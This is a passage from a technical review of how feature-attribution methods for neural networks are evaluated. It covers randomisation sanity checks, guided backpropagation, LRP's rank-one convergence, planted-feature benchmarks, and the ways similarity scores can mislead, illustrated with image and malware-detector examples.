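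A modern network responds to shapes even before training, so a method that correctly describes a random network might highlight the digit. The right map for the trained network also highlights the digit, and the two maps then match even though the method is working correctly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

In their causal account, the choice of task confounds the comparison, since it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenter explains. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

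$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(T=t\mid X=x)\,\bigl[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr]$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The probability is how likely $x$ is to belong to task $t$. The 2018 experiments correspond to using only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not:

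- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half, and the network had to tell whole digits from halved ones. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps of an ordinary, whole digit for the trained and the random network.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. Both methods highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other.
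- The third used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Only the object from one group of five classes, here the espresso, determined the label. After training to about 77% accuracy, the maps covered the espresso alone, while maps from a random network covered both halves.

Guided backpropagation therefore sometimes depends on the network. The evidence for this is thin, because it consists of example maps judged by eye, with no similarity scores. The 2018 finding still stands for images with one central object, where a user may learn nothing about the training from the method's map.

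The averaged test is also lenient. A difference on one task will usually make $\Lambda$ non-zero, so a method fails only if it ignores the network on nearly every task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores it, but say this requirement may be too weak to choose between existing methods.

Their tasks add a right answer to check a map against. When only the espresso determines the label and the network has learned the task, a map that highlights the baboon is wrong, whether or not it changes under random weights. The plain gradient can fail this test too. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image contains one block that determines the label and one that carries no information. The gradients of two standard types of network consistently highlighted both blocks. In a version where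 the informative block always sat at the top, they highlighted only that block.

### Planting a feature

For real data, the correct explanation of a classifier's decision is usually unknown. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a bird classifier may rely on the sky behind the bird, so an outline of the bird is not a reliable standard for judging explanations. "Ground truth" can also mean either the features that determine the label in the world or the features that the model uses, and Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the two in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

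Planting a feature can make the two coincide. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three datasets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. A translucent watermark appeared in a fixed place on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first dataset, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained 25 networks on each dataset and measured the chance that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, which is 0.5 if the network is guessing.

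| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, since they did worse when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. Those in the second row performed about the same with or without the watermark. An explanation that exposes shortcuts should therefore give the watermark much more weight for the networks in the first row.

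Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of LRP, and deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. The difference between training with the watermark mostly on dogs and training with it on half the images in each class accounted for only 2% to 3%.

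Someone who saw the watermark highlighted in one of these maps could not tell whether the network was using it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that visual prominence drives the attributions, largely independently of the model. Their own table casts some doubt on this, because the networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when one appeared. The watermark therefore affected their output, and a high attribution to it may have been faithful. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class may also use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture.

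The measurements have limits too. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discards the direction of the evidence. A watermark that consistently pushes towards "dog" might stand out in a signed map. They also used one type of network and default settings, and left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Their evidence is still much stronger than Yona and Greenfeld's handful of pictures, and it implies that a conspicuous planted feature can make a method look better than it is.

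The definition of the right answer can also decide who wins. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on a table with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value drops by one step:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x_1,\dots,x_j-0.01,\dots,x_3)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreement with this standard, ahead of LORE at 0.78, integrated gradients at 0.64, KernelSHAP at 0.60 and LIME at 0.56. But the standard is nearly the gradient itself, so the ranking mostly follows from the definition. On black-and-white bird silhouettes, importance was defined as the change in output when a whole part, such as a wing, was removed. The gradient scored 0.50 at separating important pixels from random ones, no better than chance, while LIME scored 0.93. LIME did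 well largely because it divides the image into patches, which keeps the empty background out of the explanation.

*XAI-Units* (2025) builds its models by hand, choosing weights so that the correct attribution can be calculated from a formula. This avoids doubt about what a network has learned, but the correct attribution still depends on a reference input, as it did for the toy detector.

### The same design for malware

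Mohammed and Zhang (2026) came close to this design in *Beyond the Wrapper*, a study of malware detectors. They assembled training sets of 8,792 Windows programs each, half of them packed malware. In the first set every harmless program was unpacked, so packing matched the label exactly, and in the last every program was packed. They then listed the important features using TRUSTEE, a tool that imitates a detector with a small decision tree. After inspecting the files, they classed about 85% to 90% of these features as traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text. But packing changes many features at once, so the design does not determine which of them a correct explanation should list.

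*Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) tests its explanations on synthetic and real malware in which people have tagged the malicious code. A detector may be relying on something other than the tagged code.

A stricter version would plant a single feature, for example a request for a made-up permission that does nothing:

1. Add the permission to 80% of the malicious training apps and 20% of the harmless ones, chosen at random within each class, and train the detector.
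2. Delete the permission from test apps that have it and check that the malware score falls. If it doesn't, the detector never learned the feature and the test can't proceed.
3. Explain the verdicts and record the permission's rank and sign.
4. Repeat with a control detector whose training data had the permission in half of each class. The permission should drop down the ranking.

Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text classifiers that plants known words, verifies that the model uses them and then checks how the explanation ranks them. A detector may ignore the planted feature because the other features suffice. The remedy in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) is to reassign labels so that the original features predict them less well.

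These percentages also determine the size of the correct attribution. In a detector that makes the best use of the data, the permission's presence raises the logit by $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ and its absence lowers it by the same amount. If the detector is linear and the classes are equally large, SHAP should give +1.39 when the permission is present and −1.39 when it is absent. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives 2.77 and 0 instead, so it would not show that the absence counted in an app's favour.

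Step 2 also guards against a false success. Conditional SHAP credits unused copies of a feature, and Mohseni and colleagues prove that an unused feature $R$ need not even be a copy. It gets credit if it merely helps to predict a feature $B$ that the detector does use. When the detector's output is $g(B)$, the unused feature receives

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

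Suppose a detector recognises malware perfectly from $B$, outputs 1 for malware and 0 otherwise, and ignores the planted permission. Of the apps with the permission, 80% are malicious, compared with 50% of all apps, so SHAP assigns $\tfrac12(0.8-0.5)=0.15$ to the permission and only 0.35 to $B$. The explanation would list the planted feature, and the experimenter would wrongly count that as a success. If the permission appeared mostly on harmless apps in the data used to compute SHAP, it would get −0.15 for the same detector.

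The learning software can also matter. In a longer run of their experiment with copied features, Mohseni and colleagues added up to 100 copies per group. With LightGBM, a common program for building tree ensembles, the original features lost about 45% of their attribution on average, and the losses settled into a narrow range. With XGBoost, another such program, the average loss was 38%, but some groups lost more than 80% and others briefly gained attribution.

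## Why some methods ignore the model

Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one, and the junco's outline remained visible in the integrated gradients maps. Both results follow from the methods' formulas, but for different reasons. A network with a single filter is enough to show why part of the picture remains.

### Edges in an untrained network

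Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((w*x)_{ij}\bigr)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it is not. A pixel affects only the nine units whose windows contain it. Each of these that is active contributes the filter weight it applies to that pixel, and the inactive ones contribute nothing:

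$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l\in\{-1,0,1\}}w_{kl}\,a_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

The image affects this formula only by determining which of the nine units are on, so for a given filter the gradient can take at most $2^9=512$ different values. In an area of uniform brightness, every unit computes the brightness times the sum of the filter's weights, so the units are either all on or all off. Uniform areas therefore get the same gradient whether they are bright or dark, and the gradient changes only where the brightness changes.

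For example, a single row of pixels has brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right. An arbitrary filter multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by 0.5, the pixel itself by −0.9 and its right neighbour by 0.3. A second filter has the same weights with their signs reversed.

| Pixel brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first filter | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
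| Gradient, reversed filter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two networks have opposite weights, but their maps differ only by a constant, and both mark the edge. Some edges don't show up in the maps because they don't switch any unit on or off. But a real network has many filters, and a sharp edge will usually switch some of them.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM mark the same places in a photograph as an edge detector, which uses no model. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, both methods produced maps much like those for the full photograph. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, since a person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily take it as the reason for the classifier's answer "bird".

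They suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds for networks with many layers. It can't be the full explanation, because the plain gradient of a deep network does change when the weights are randomized. The single-filter network adds up its units, so each of them counts positively. In an ordinary network, later layers weight some units positively and others negatively, and when the weights are random, the contributions largely cancel.

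Edges can also survive in a map because layers that have not yet been randomized still contain trained filters. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports a weight test on a crop disease classifier, using 40 images from four apple classes. SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the output layer was randomized, and 0.81 after the last feature block was randomized too. *FedXCrop* attributes this similarity to low-level image structure. But the correlation fell to 0.32 when the next group of blocks was also randomized, so much of the similarity probably came from trained filters in those blocks and not from the photographs alone.

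### What happens when negative signals are dropped

Guided backpropagation prevents the cancellation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the consequence for a network with one hidden layer of $N$ random filters. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $V_i$ the weight that connects this filter to the class being explained. Up to a constant, the patch receives

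$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(V_i)\,w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

The plain gradient uses $h(V_i)=V_i$. Half of these weights are negative, so with random weights the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation uses $h(V_i)=\max(V_i,0)$ and keeps only filters with a positive connection to the class. The indicator already limits the sum to active filters, whose weight vectors all point to the same side as the patch. Their sideways components cancel, and their average points in the direction of $y$:

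$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\bigr]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

for normally distributed weights with variance 1. The map is therefore an approximate copy of the image, and the class has dropped out of the formula.

The copy is good only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit reads the entire input, so the patch is the whole image. A random network of this type with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise for a full-size photograph. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller photograph, the copy was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

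The formula also roughly estimates how strongly the input would show through in explanations of malware detectors. In a fully connected network with $p$ inputs and $N$ hidden units, the copy of the input is about $\sqrt{N/p}/\pi$ times as strong as the noise. For 10,000 app features and 200 units the ratio is 0.045, so guided backpropagation on a detector with random weights would produce mostly noise. The copy is stronger relative to the noise in a detector that slides short filters along raw bytecode, because each filter reads only a few instructions.

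Training changes guided backpropagation's copy of the input image without making it specific to a class. The trained filters respond to edges and certain textures, so patches without them disappear from the map. But in VGG-16, the units of the first fully connected layer all have almost the same guided backpropagation map, so the later layers' weights make little difference. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. A network with trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers also gave almost the same map as the fully trained network.

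The 2018 results somewhat overstated the problem. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomized. In the corrected test, guided backpropagation still ignored the last layer, so it can't explain the decision. But its maps depend on the early layers, as Nie and colleagues' analysis implies.

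### Long products of non-negative matrices

Several variants of LRP fail in another way. They use the $z^+$ rule, which shares out a unit's relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively to it:

$$R_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}R_j,\qquad Z_{ij}=\frac{\max(a_iw_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(a_kw_{kj},0)}$$

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z$ that has no negative entries and whose columns each sum to 1. The complete explanation is $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r$, where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input and $r$ holds the relevance at the top. If one top unit holds all the relevance, the explanation is the corresponding column of the product $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n$.

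Consider a toy detector with two input features, two units in each layer and three layers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.556&0.496\\0.444&0.504\end{pmatrix}$$

If the first top unit stands for "malicious" and the second for "harmless", the explanations for the two verdicts are (0.556, 0.444) and (0.496, 0.504), which are nearly the same. The cosine similarity between the columns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rises from 0.84 for the first matrix alone to 0.97 for the product of the first two and 0.99 for all three. In this example, the three matrices multiply the gap between the columns by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively, so each extra layer narrows it.

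Negative entries can prevent this. Changing the 0.4 in each of the first two matrices to −0.4 and the 0.3 in the third to −0.3 makes the columns of the product (0.428, 0.060) and (−0.300, 0.396). Their cosine similarity is −0.49, so the two verdicts get clearly different explanations.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the first outcome is typical. Take an endless sequence of non-negative matrices that settles down to a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product then approaches a matrix $c\gamma^{T}$ of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Whatever relevance $v$ the later layers supply, the result is

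$$c\gamma^{T}v=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

The later layers can change only the number $\gamma^{T}v$, which scales the map or flips its sign. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes any difference in scale.

The proof uses the cone spanned by the columns of a non-negative matrix. Multiplying the matrix by another non-negative matrix mixes these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the original cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone shrinks to a line.

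The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has 16, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in actual networks. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, sent both back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. They used 200 images, with five random vectors for each.

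| Method | Result of sending random relevance back |
|---|---|
| LRP with the $z^+$ rule, Deep Taylor, Excitation Backprop | Converges quickly, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP with positive parts weighted 2 and negative parts 1 | Converges too, though the theorem does not cover it |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Converges, PatternAttribution more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Converges, but the backward pass is not a matrix product, so the theorem does not apply |
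| DeepLIFT, LRP with the plain rule | Does not converge |

DeepLIFT avoids this fault because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. LRP with the plain rule is equivalent to gradient times input on ReLU networks, and ε-LRP uses the same rule with a small added constant. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM use true gradients, and LIME and KernelSHAP don't use backpropagation, so none of these methods has this fault, though they may have others.

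A $z^+$ map can therefore be the same for opposite verdicts. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps that explained "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were almost indistinguishable. A malware analyst could likewise get the same list of evidence for a file being malicious as for it being harmless.

Convergence can be incomplete in convolutional networks. A filter that covers a single position mixes information between channels but not between positions, so the columns for different positions stay at right angles and the map converges separately at each position. Larger filters with overlapping windows mix the positions, and in ResNet-50 the last few layers are enough to make the map converge considerably over the whole image.

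This also limits a common remedy, which uses the plain rule in the fully connected layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the top layers then does change the maps, but mainly by making some regions brighter and others darker, while the details within each region stay the same. A similarity score that responds to regional brightness would make this method look more sensitive to the model than it is.

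Newer studies measure the backward calculation separately from the map it produces. *Playing the network backward* treats a form of LRP as a collection of paths from the output to the input, and measures how much the distribution over these paths changes in the weight test. The paths of the trained and randomised networks differed about as much as the paths of two random networks. Yet the maps from before and after randomisation still had an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454 on the transformer ViT-B/16, the highest of any method tested. Adding up the paths at each pixel had hidden much of the change in the calculation.

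### One account for both failures

Guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule produce similar-looking maps, but Nie and colleagues explain only the first and Sixt and colleagues only the second. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a common cause in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They call a backward rule a negative filtering rule if it increases the inner product between the backpropagated signal and the layer's activations by deleting terms. They prove that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the $z^+$ rule are all negative filtering rules.

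In their first theorem, Zheng and colleagues prove that any such rule approximately reproduces the input of a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters. They assume only that the weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed that each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The rule reproduces the input for the same reason as before. ReLU removes the vectors that point away from the input, the backward rule removes the terms with a reversed sign, and the rest average out to the input.

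The second theorem extends the idea to deeper networks. If the signal arriving at a layer resembles that layer's activations, the next map down resembles its input at least as closely as it would if the signal were random. The proof assumes that the layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries. Randomising the top layers therefore doesn't disturb the resemblance, which can build up again as the signal passes down through the network.

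Zheng and colleagues tested the milder assumption by filling VGG-16 with weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which is not normal but favours no direction. The maps matched the input about as well as with normally distributed weights. They matched it considerably less well with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions over others. These results support Zheng and colleagues' theory over the earlier one.

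Another of their experiments is less convincing. They deleted weights instead of randomising them, for example keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a linear layer, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the claim by Sixt and colleagues that later layers never matter. But deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce columns of zeros or columns at right angles, and the rank-one theorem excludes both cases.

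Zheng and colleagues judge the methods more favourably than their predecessors did. In their view, the maps show which information from the input the network uses and should not be read as importance scores. In a trained VGG-16, the background does fade, because it activates few units in the higher layers. But "uses" here means only that the information passed through active units. On a random network, the map shows the whole photograph, even though the network has no reasonable grounds for its decision. This interpretation therefore gives little help to an analyst who wants to know why a file was flagged.

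### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and integrated gradients don't modify the backward pass. The outline that remains in their maps comes largely from the final step, which multiplies by the input. Adebayo and colleagues got the same outline when they multiplied an image by random vectors instead of gradients. ε-LRP also in effect multiplies by the input, which helps explain why it kept some structure in the weight test even though its backward pass doesn't converge.

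For a malware detector, suppose an app has 50 of 1,000 possible yes-or-no features, and replace the gradients of two detectors with independent random numbers. Gradient times input gives the 950 absent features an attribution of 0 in both cases. Comparing the two explanations gives these expected values:

| Comparison | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation without signs, all features | 0.999 |
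| Rank correlation with signs, all features | 0 |
| Share of the top ten that both lists contain | 0.2 |
| The same share if each list drew on all 1,000 features | 0.01 |

The first value comes from the formula for shared zeros, with $z=0.95$. For a single app, the signed correlation is typically within about 0.14 of zero. The overlap is 0.2 because each list contains ten features drawn at random from the same 50, so a feature on the first list has a 10/50 chance of being on the second.

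A researcher who assumed a chance level of 0.01 would find the overlap twenty times higher than expected and might conclude that the detectors rely on similar evidence. The correct chance level is the length of the list divided by the number of features present in the app. For an app with only 20 features, it is 0.5, so two randomly chosen top-ten lists would share five features on average.

The zeros also make a random explanation look plausible. Every entry in the top ten is something the app does, such as reading text messages or starting at boot, so an analyst can confirm each one in the app's code. But this check doesn't show why the detector classified the app as it did.

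Leaving out the multiplication removes the effect. In the Inception experiments by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two gradient-based relatives of SHAP were all sensitive to the weights without it. On MNIST, integrated gradients without the multiplication also largely lost the outline of the digit after training on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation never included the multiplication and failed anyway, which confirms that its failure has another cause. However, without the multiplication, the attributions no longer add up to the change in the score.

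The effect was much weaker for film reviews, where the positive and negative terms in each word's sum largely cancel. The input still affects the size of the sum through the length of the word's vector $x-x'$, but this length usually varies far less between words than brightness does between pixels. Few words match the reference exactly. A malware detector that represents instructions as vectors should therefore behave more like the text model, while one that reads a list of permissions should behave more like the digit classifier. Padding is an exception, because its attribution is 0 under any weights if the reference is also made of padding.

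### Making labels compete

An outline that comes from the input appears in the maps for all labels, whether or not the network chose them. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, use this to remove it. For a handwritten 3, they computed gradient times input for each of the ten digits, and the 3 was clearly visible in every map. Their repair works as follows:

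1. Compute the attribution of every feature for every label.
2. If a feature's attribution for the chosen label is positive, keep it only if no other label gives the feature a higher one.
3. If it is negative, keep it only if no other label gives the feature a lower one.
4. Set all other attributions to 0.

Comparing labels in this way requires attributions on a common scale. In a ReLU network without additive constants, multiplying the input by $\lambda$ multiplies the logit by $\lambda$. Differentiating $f(\lambda x)=\lambda f(x)$ at $\lambda=1$ gives $x\cdot\nabla f(x)=f(x)$, so the attributions for a label add up to its logit. For VGG-19, which has additive constants, Gupta and Arora found a roughly linear relationship between this sum and the logit.

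With random weights, each of $k$ labels is equally likely to have the highest attribution for a feature, so they expect a share $1-1/k$ of the map to go blank. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative attributions, which doubles what survives. If the attributions are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the surviving share of the features present is

$$\frac{2}{k}\bigl(1-2^{-k}\bigr)$$

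This is 0.2% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 20% for ten digits. A trained network keeps more because the chosen label's logit is well above the others, often two to four times as high, and each label's attributions are concentrated on relatively few pixels. If each label's attributions cover a fifth of the pixels, and those pixels are unrelated from label to label, two labels overlap on only 4% of the pixels.

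In Gupta and Arora's experiments, the repaired maps for a bird on VGG-19 became almost blank as soon as any layer was randomized, while plain gradient times input still showed the bird. The digit also disappeared from the maps when the model was trained on shuffled labels. The repair weakened the bird's outline in LRP maps on VGG-16 but didn't remove it. Gupta and Arora support these results with example pictures and give no similarity scores.

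The repair does much less for a detector that chooses only between "malicious" and "harmless". With two labels, the formula leaves 75% of the present features in the explanation of a random detector. If the two logits are exact opposites, as they effectively are when the detector has a single output, the repair removes no features. For a classifier that sorts malware into 20 families, the formula would leave about 10%, so the repair could be useful there.

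The repaired explanation can still leave out evidence that the classifier used. Suppose a classifier assigns an app to a family of banking trojans with a logit of 3.5, ahead of a spyware family with 2.7. Permission to read text messages adds 2.0 to the banking logit and 2.5 to the spyware logit, while starting at boot adds 1.5 and 0.2. The repaired explanation for "banking trojan" leaves out the text-message permission, the largest contribution to the banking logit, because it contributes even more to spyware. That is reasonable if the analyst wants to know why the classifier ranked banking trojans above spyware, but misleading if the analyst wants to know what raised the banking logit.

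Competition between labels also can't recover information that the backward pass has already lost. If LRP maps have converged to a single direction, all labels get the same picture at different strengths. Competition then assigns the entire picture to the label with the strongest positive map and leaves the maps of labels with weaker positive maps blank. Randomising the output layer would usually blank the original label's map. This would look like a pass on the sanity check, even though the picture never showed which features mattered to that label. Sixt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about contrastive LRP, which subtracts the other labels' map from the chosen label's. The difference depends on the label, but the two maps are still almost identical.

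## What a pass or a fail proves

Guided backpropagation failed the weight test of 2018 and the plain gradient passed it, but Binder and colleagues ranked the two in the opposite order using a different test. They used three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 images. For each explanation, they found the 30 regions with the highest average attribution, replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. Confidence should fall quickly if the explanation points to pixels that the classifier relies on.

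Confidence fell considerably faster for guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP than for the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The gradient-based methods did better in the cascade, which was run on the same networks.

Most of these researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. They concede that occlusion has its own faults, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike the training images. A method that merely outlines the object might also do well, because blurring a bird's outline will hurt most bird classifiers. The disagreement therefore doesn't settle which methods are better, but Binder and colleagues found two weaknesses in the weight test that could explain it.

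### Why noise gets the best score

The weight test often uses structural similarity. For one window of the two maps, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{C_2+2s_{AB}}{C_2+v_A+v_B}\times\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the same window in two maps, $A$ from the trained network and $B$ from the randomised one. Their means are $m_A$ and $m_B$, their variances are $v_A$ and $v_B$, and their covariance is $s_{AB}$. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by a number near zero. The left fraction, which contains the covariance, compares the patterns, and the right fraction compares average brightness.

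For maps with values from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If both windows have a variance of 0.04, the covariance term takes these values:

| Relation between the two maps | Covariance | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.04 | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| The same maps after noise has replaced half of their variance | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Unrelated noise | 0 | 0.011 |

A low score is good in the weight test, so the noise in the last row has the best result. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and variances, no map with a non-negative covariance can score lower. Negative covariances hardly change this. The covariance term reaches zero at a covariance of $-C_2/2$, which here means a correlation of about −0.01.

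The third row is the practical problem, because adding noise to an explanation makes it worse but halves its score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are very noisy because they can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. Gradient times input has the same noise, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad have less because they average many gradients.

Other similarity measures have the same weakness. Rank correlation, again leaving out negative values, is also lowest for unrelated maps. If two maps are each scaled so that their average squared value is 1, the mean squared difference between them is $2-2\,\mathbb{E}[AB]$, which equals 2 for unrelated maps that average zero. Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients. They suspect noise is the cause, but a noise-free method that depended strongly on the weights could also reach 2.

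An experimenter can check for noise by keeping the weights fixed and explaining two nearly identical inputs. If those explanations already differ greatly, a similar difference after randomizing the weights proves little.

### What survives in a half-random network

The cascade randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of its steps. Binder and colleagues write the network as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomised upper ones. If a pixel doesn't affect $\phi(x)$, it can't affect the output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful explanation must give that pixel an attribution near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

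They illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept the network up to its twelfth layer, randomized the remaining weights five times, and computed LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The outlines of the fish and the ball remained visible in these maps, while the lake and the grass stayed blank. A map of the twelfth layer's activations had a similar pattern. Three photographs and one explanation method are weak evidence, but the argument about unresponsive pixels doesn't depend on them.

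Some networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so information can bypass the block's weights. Near a given input, such a network behaves roughly like a sum $A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$, where the random weights $\theta_R$ affect only $A$.

Suppose that the skip path of a small malware detector contributes 2.0, 1.0 and −1.5 for an app's three features, and the path through the weights contributes 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The attributions are then 2.3, 0.8 and −1.4. If randomizing the weights changes the second set of contributions to −0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the attributions become 1.6, 1.3 and −1.3. The features keep their order, as they should. The detector's score has only moved from 1.7 to 1.6, so an explanation that changed completely would misdescribe the detector.

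Binder and colleagues observed the same effect in ResNet-34. After they randomised one convolutional layer in a late block, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. The LRP maps barely changed, and the part of the explanation that ran through the skip connection stayed almost the same.

Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay important. Take a unit in the first random layer, which multiplies each activation below it by a random weight and adds up the results. Divide those activations into a large group of values and a small one, containing $n_L$ and $n_S$ activations, such that every value in the large group is at least $K$ times every value in the small group. With normally distributed weights, each group's sum is normal with mean zero, so the ratio of the sums follows a Cauchy distribution. If the large values have a positive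 sum, the probability that the small values outweigh it is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

This is about 6% for groups of equal size and $K=5$. Image regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually dominate a random layer's output too, and explanations such as gradient times input and LRP will highlight them again.

The 6% depends on the setting. If only the size of each sum matters, as in a display of absolute values, the probability doubles to about 13%. The formula gives 17% with nine small activations for every large one, and 35% with a hundred. A malware detector with a few strong signals and many weak ones could therefore lose more of its old explanation than an image classifier. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities for their three networks from the activations on 1,000 images and found them low. In some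 layers of ResNet-50 they were almost zero, because half of the activations there were close to zero.

The bound covers a single unit, and its extension to whole networks is based on example pictures. The argument also weakens as the randomization moves down through the layers, because $\phi$ eventually becomes random too. It can't be used to excuse LRP with the $z^+$ rule, because those maps converge to one picture regardless of the upper layers.

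### A yes or a no, but not a ranking

Binder and colleagues accept the premise that an explanation should change when the model does. They conclude that a similarity score can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but should not be used to rank methods. If method A scores 0.2 and method B scores 0.4, A may depend more on the weights, A's explanations may be noisier, or B may be correctly showing features that the random layers left intact.

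They suggest comparing only the features that the lower layers respond to, and removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both corrections require knowledge of the particular network, so the test would no longer work the same way for every model. They also advise using several kinds of test together.

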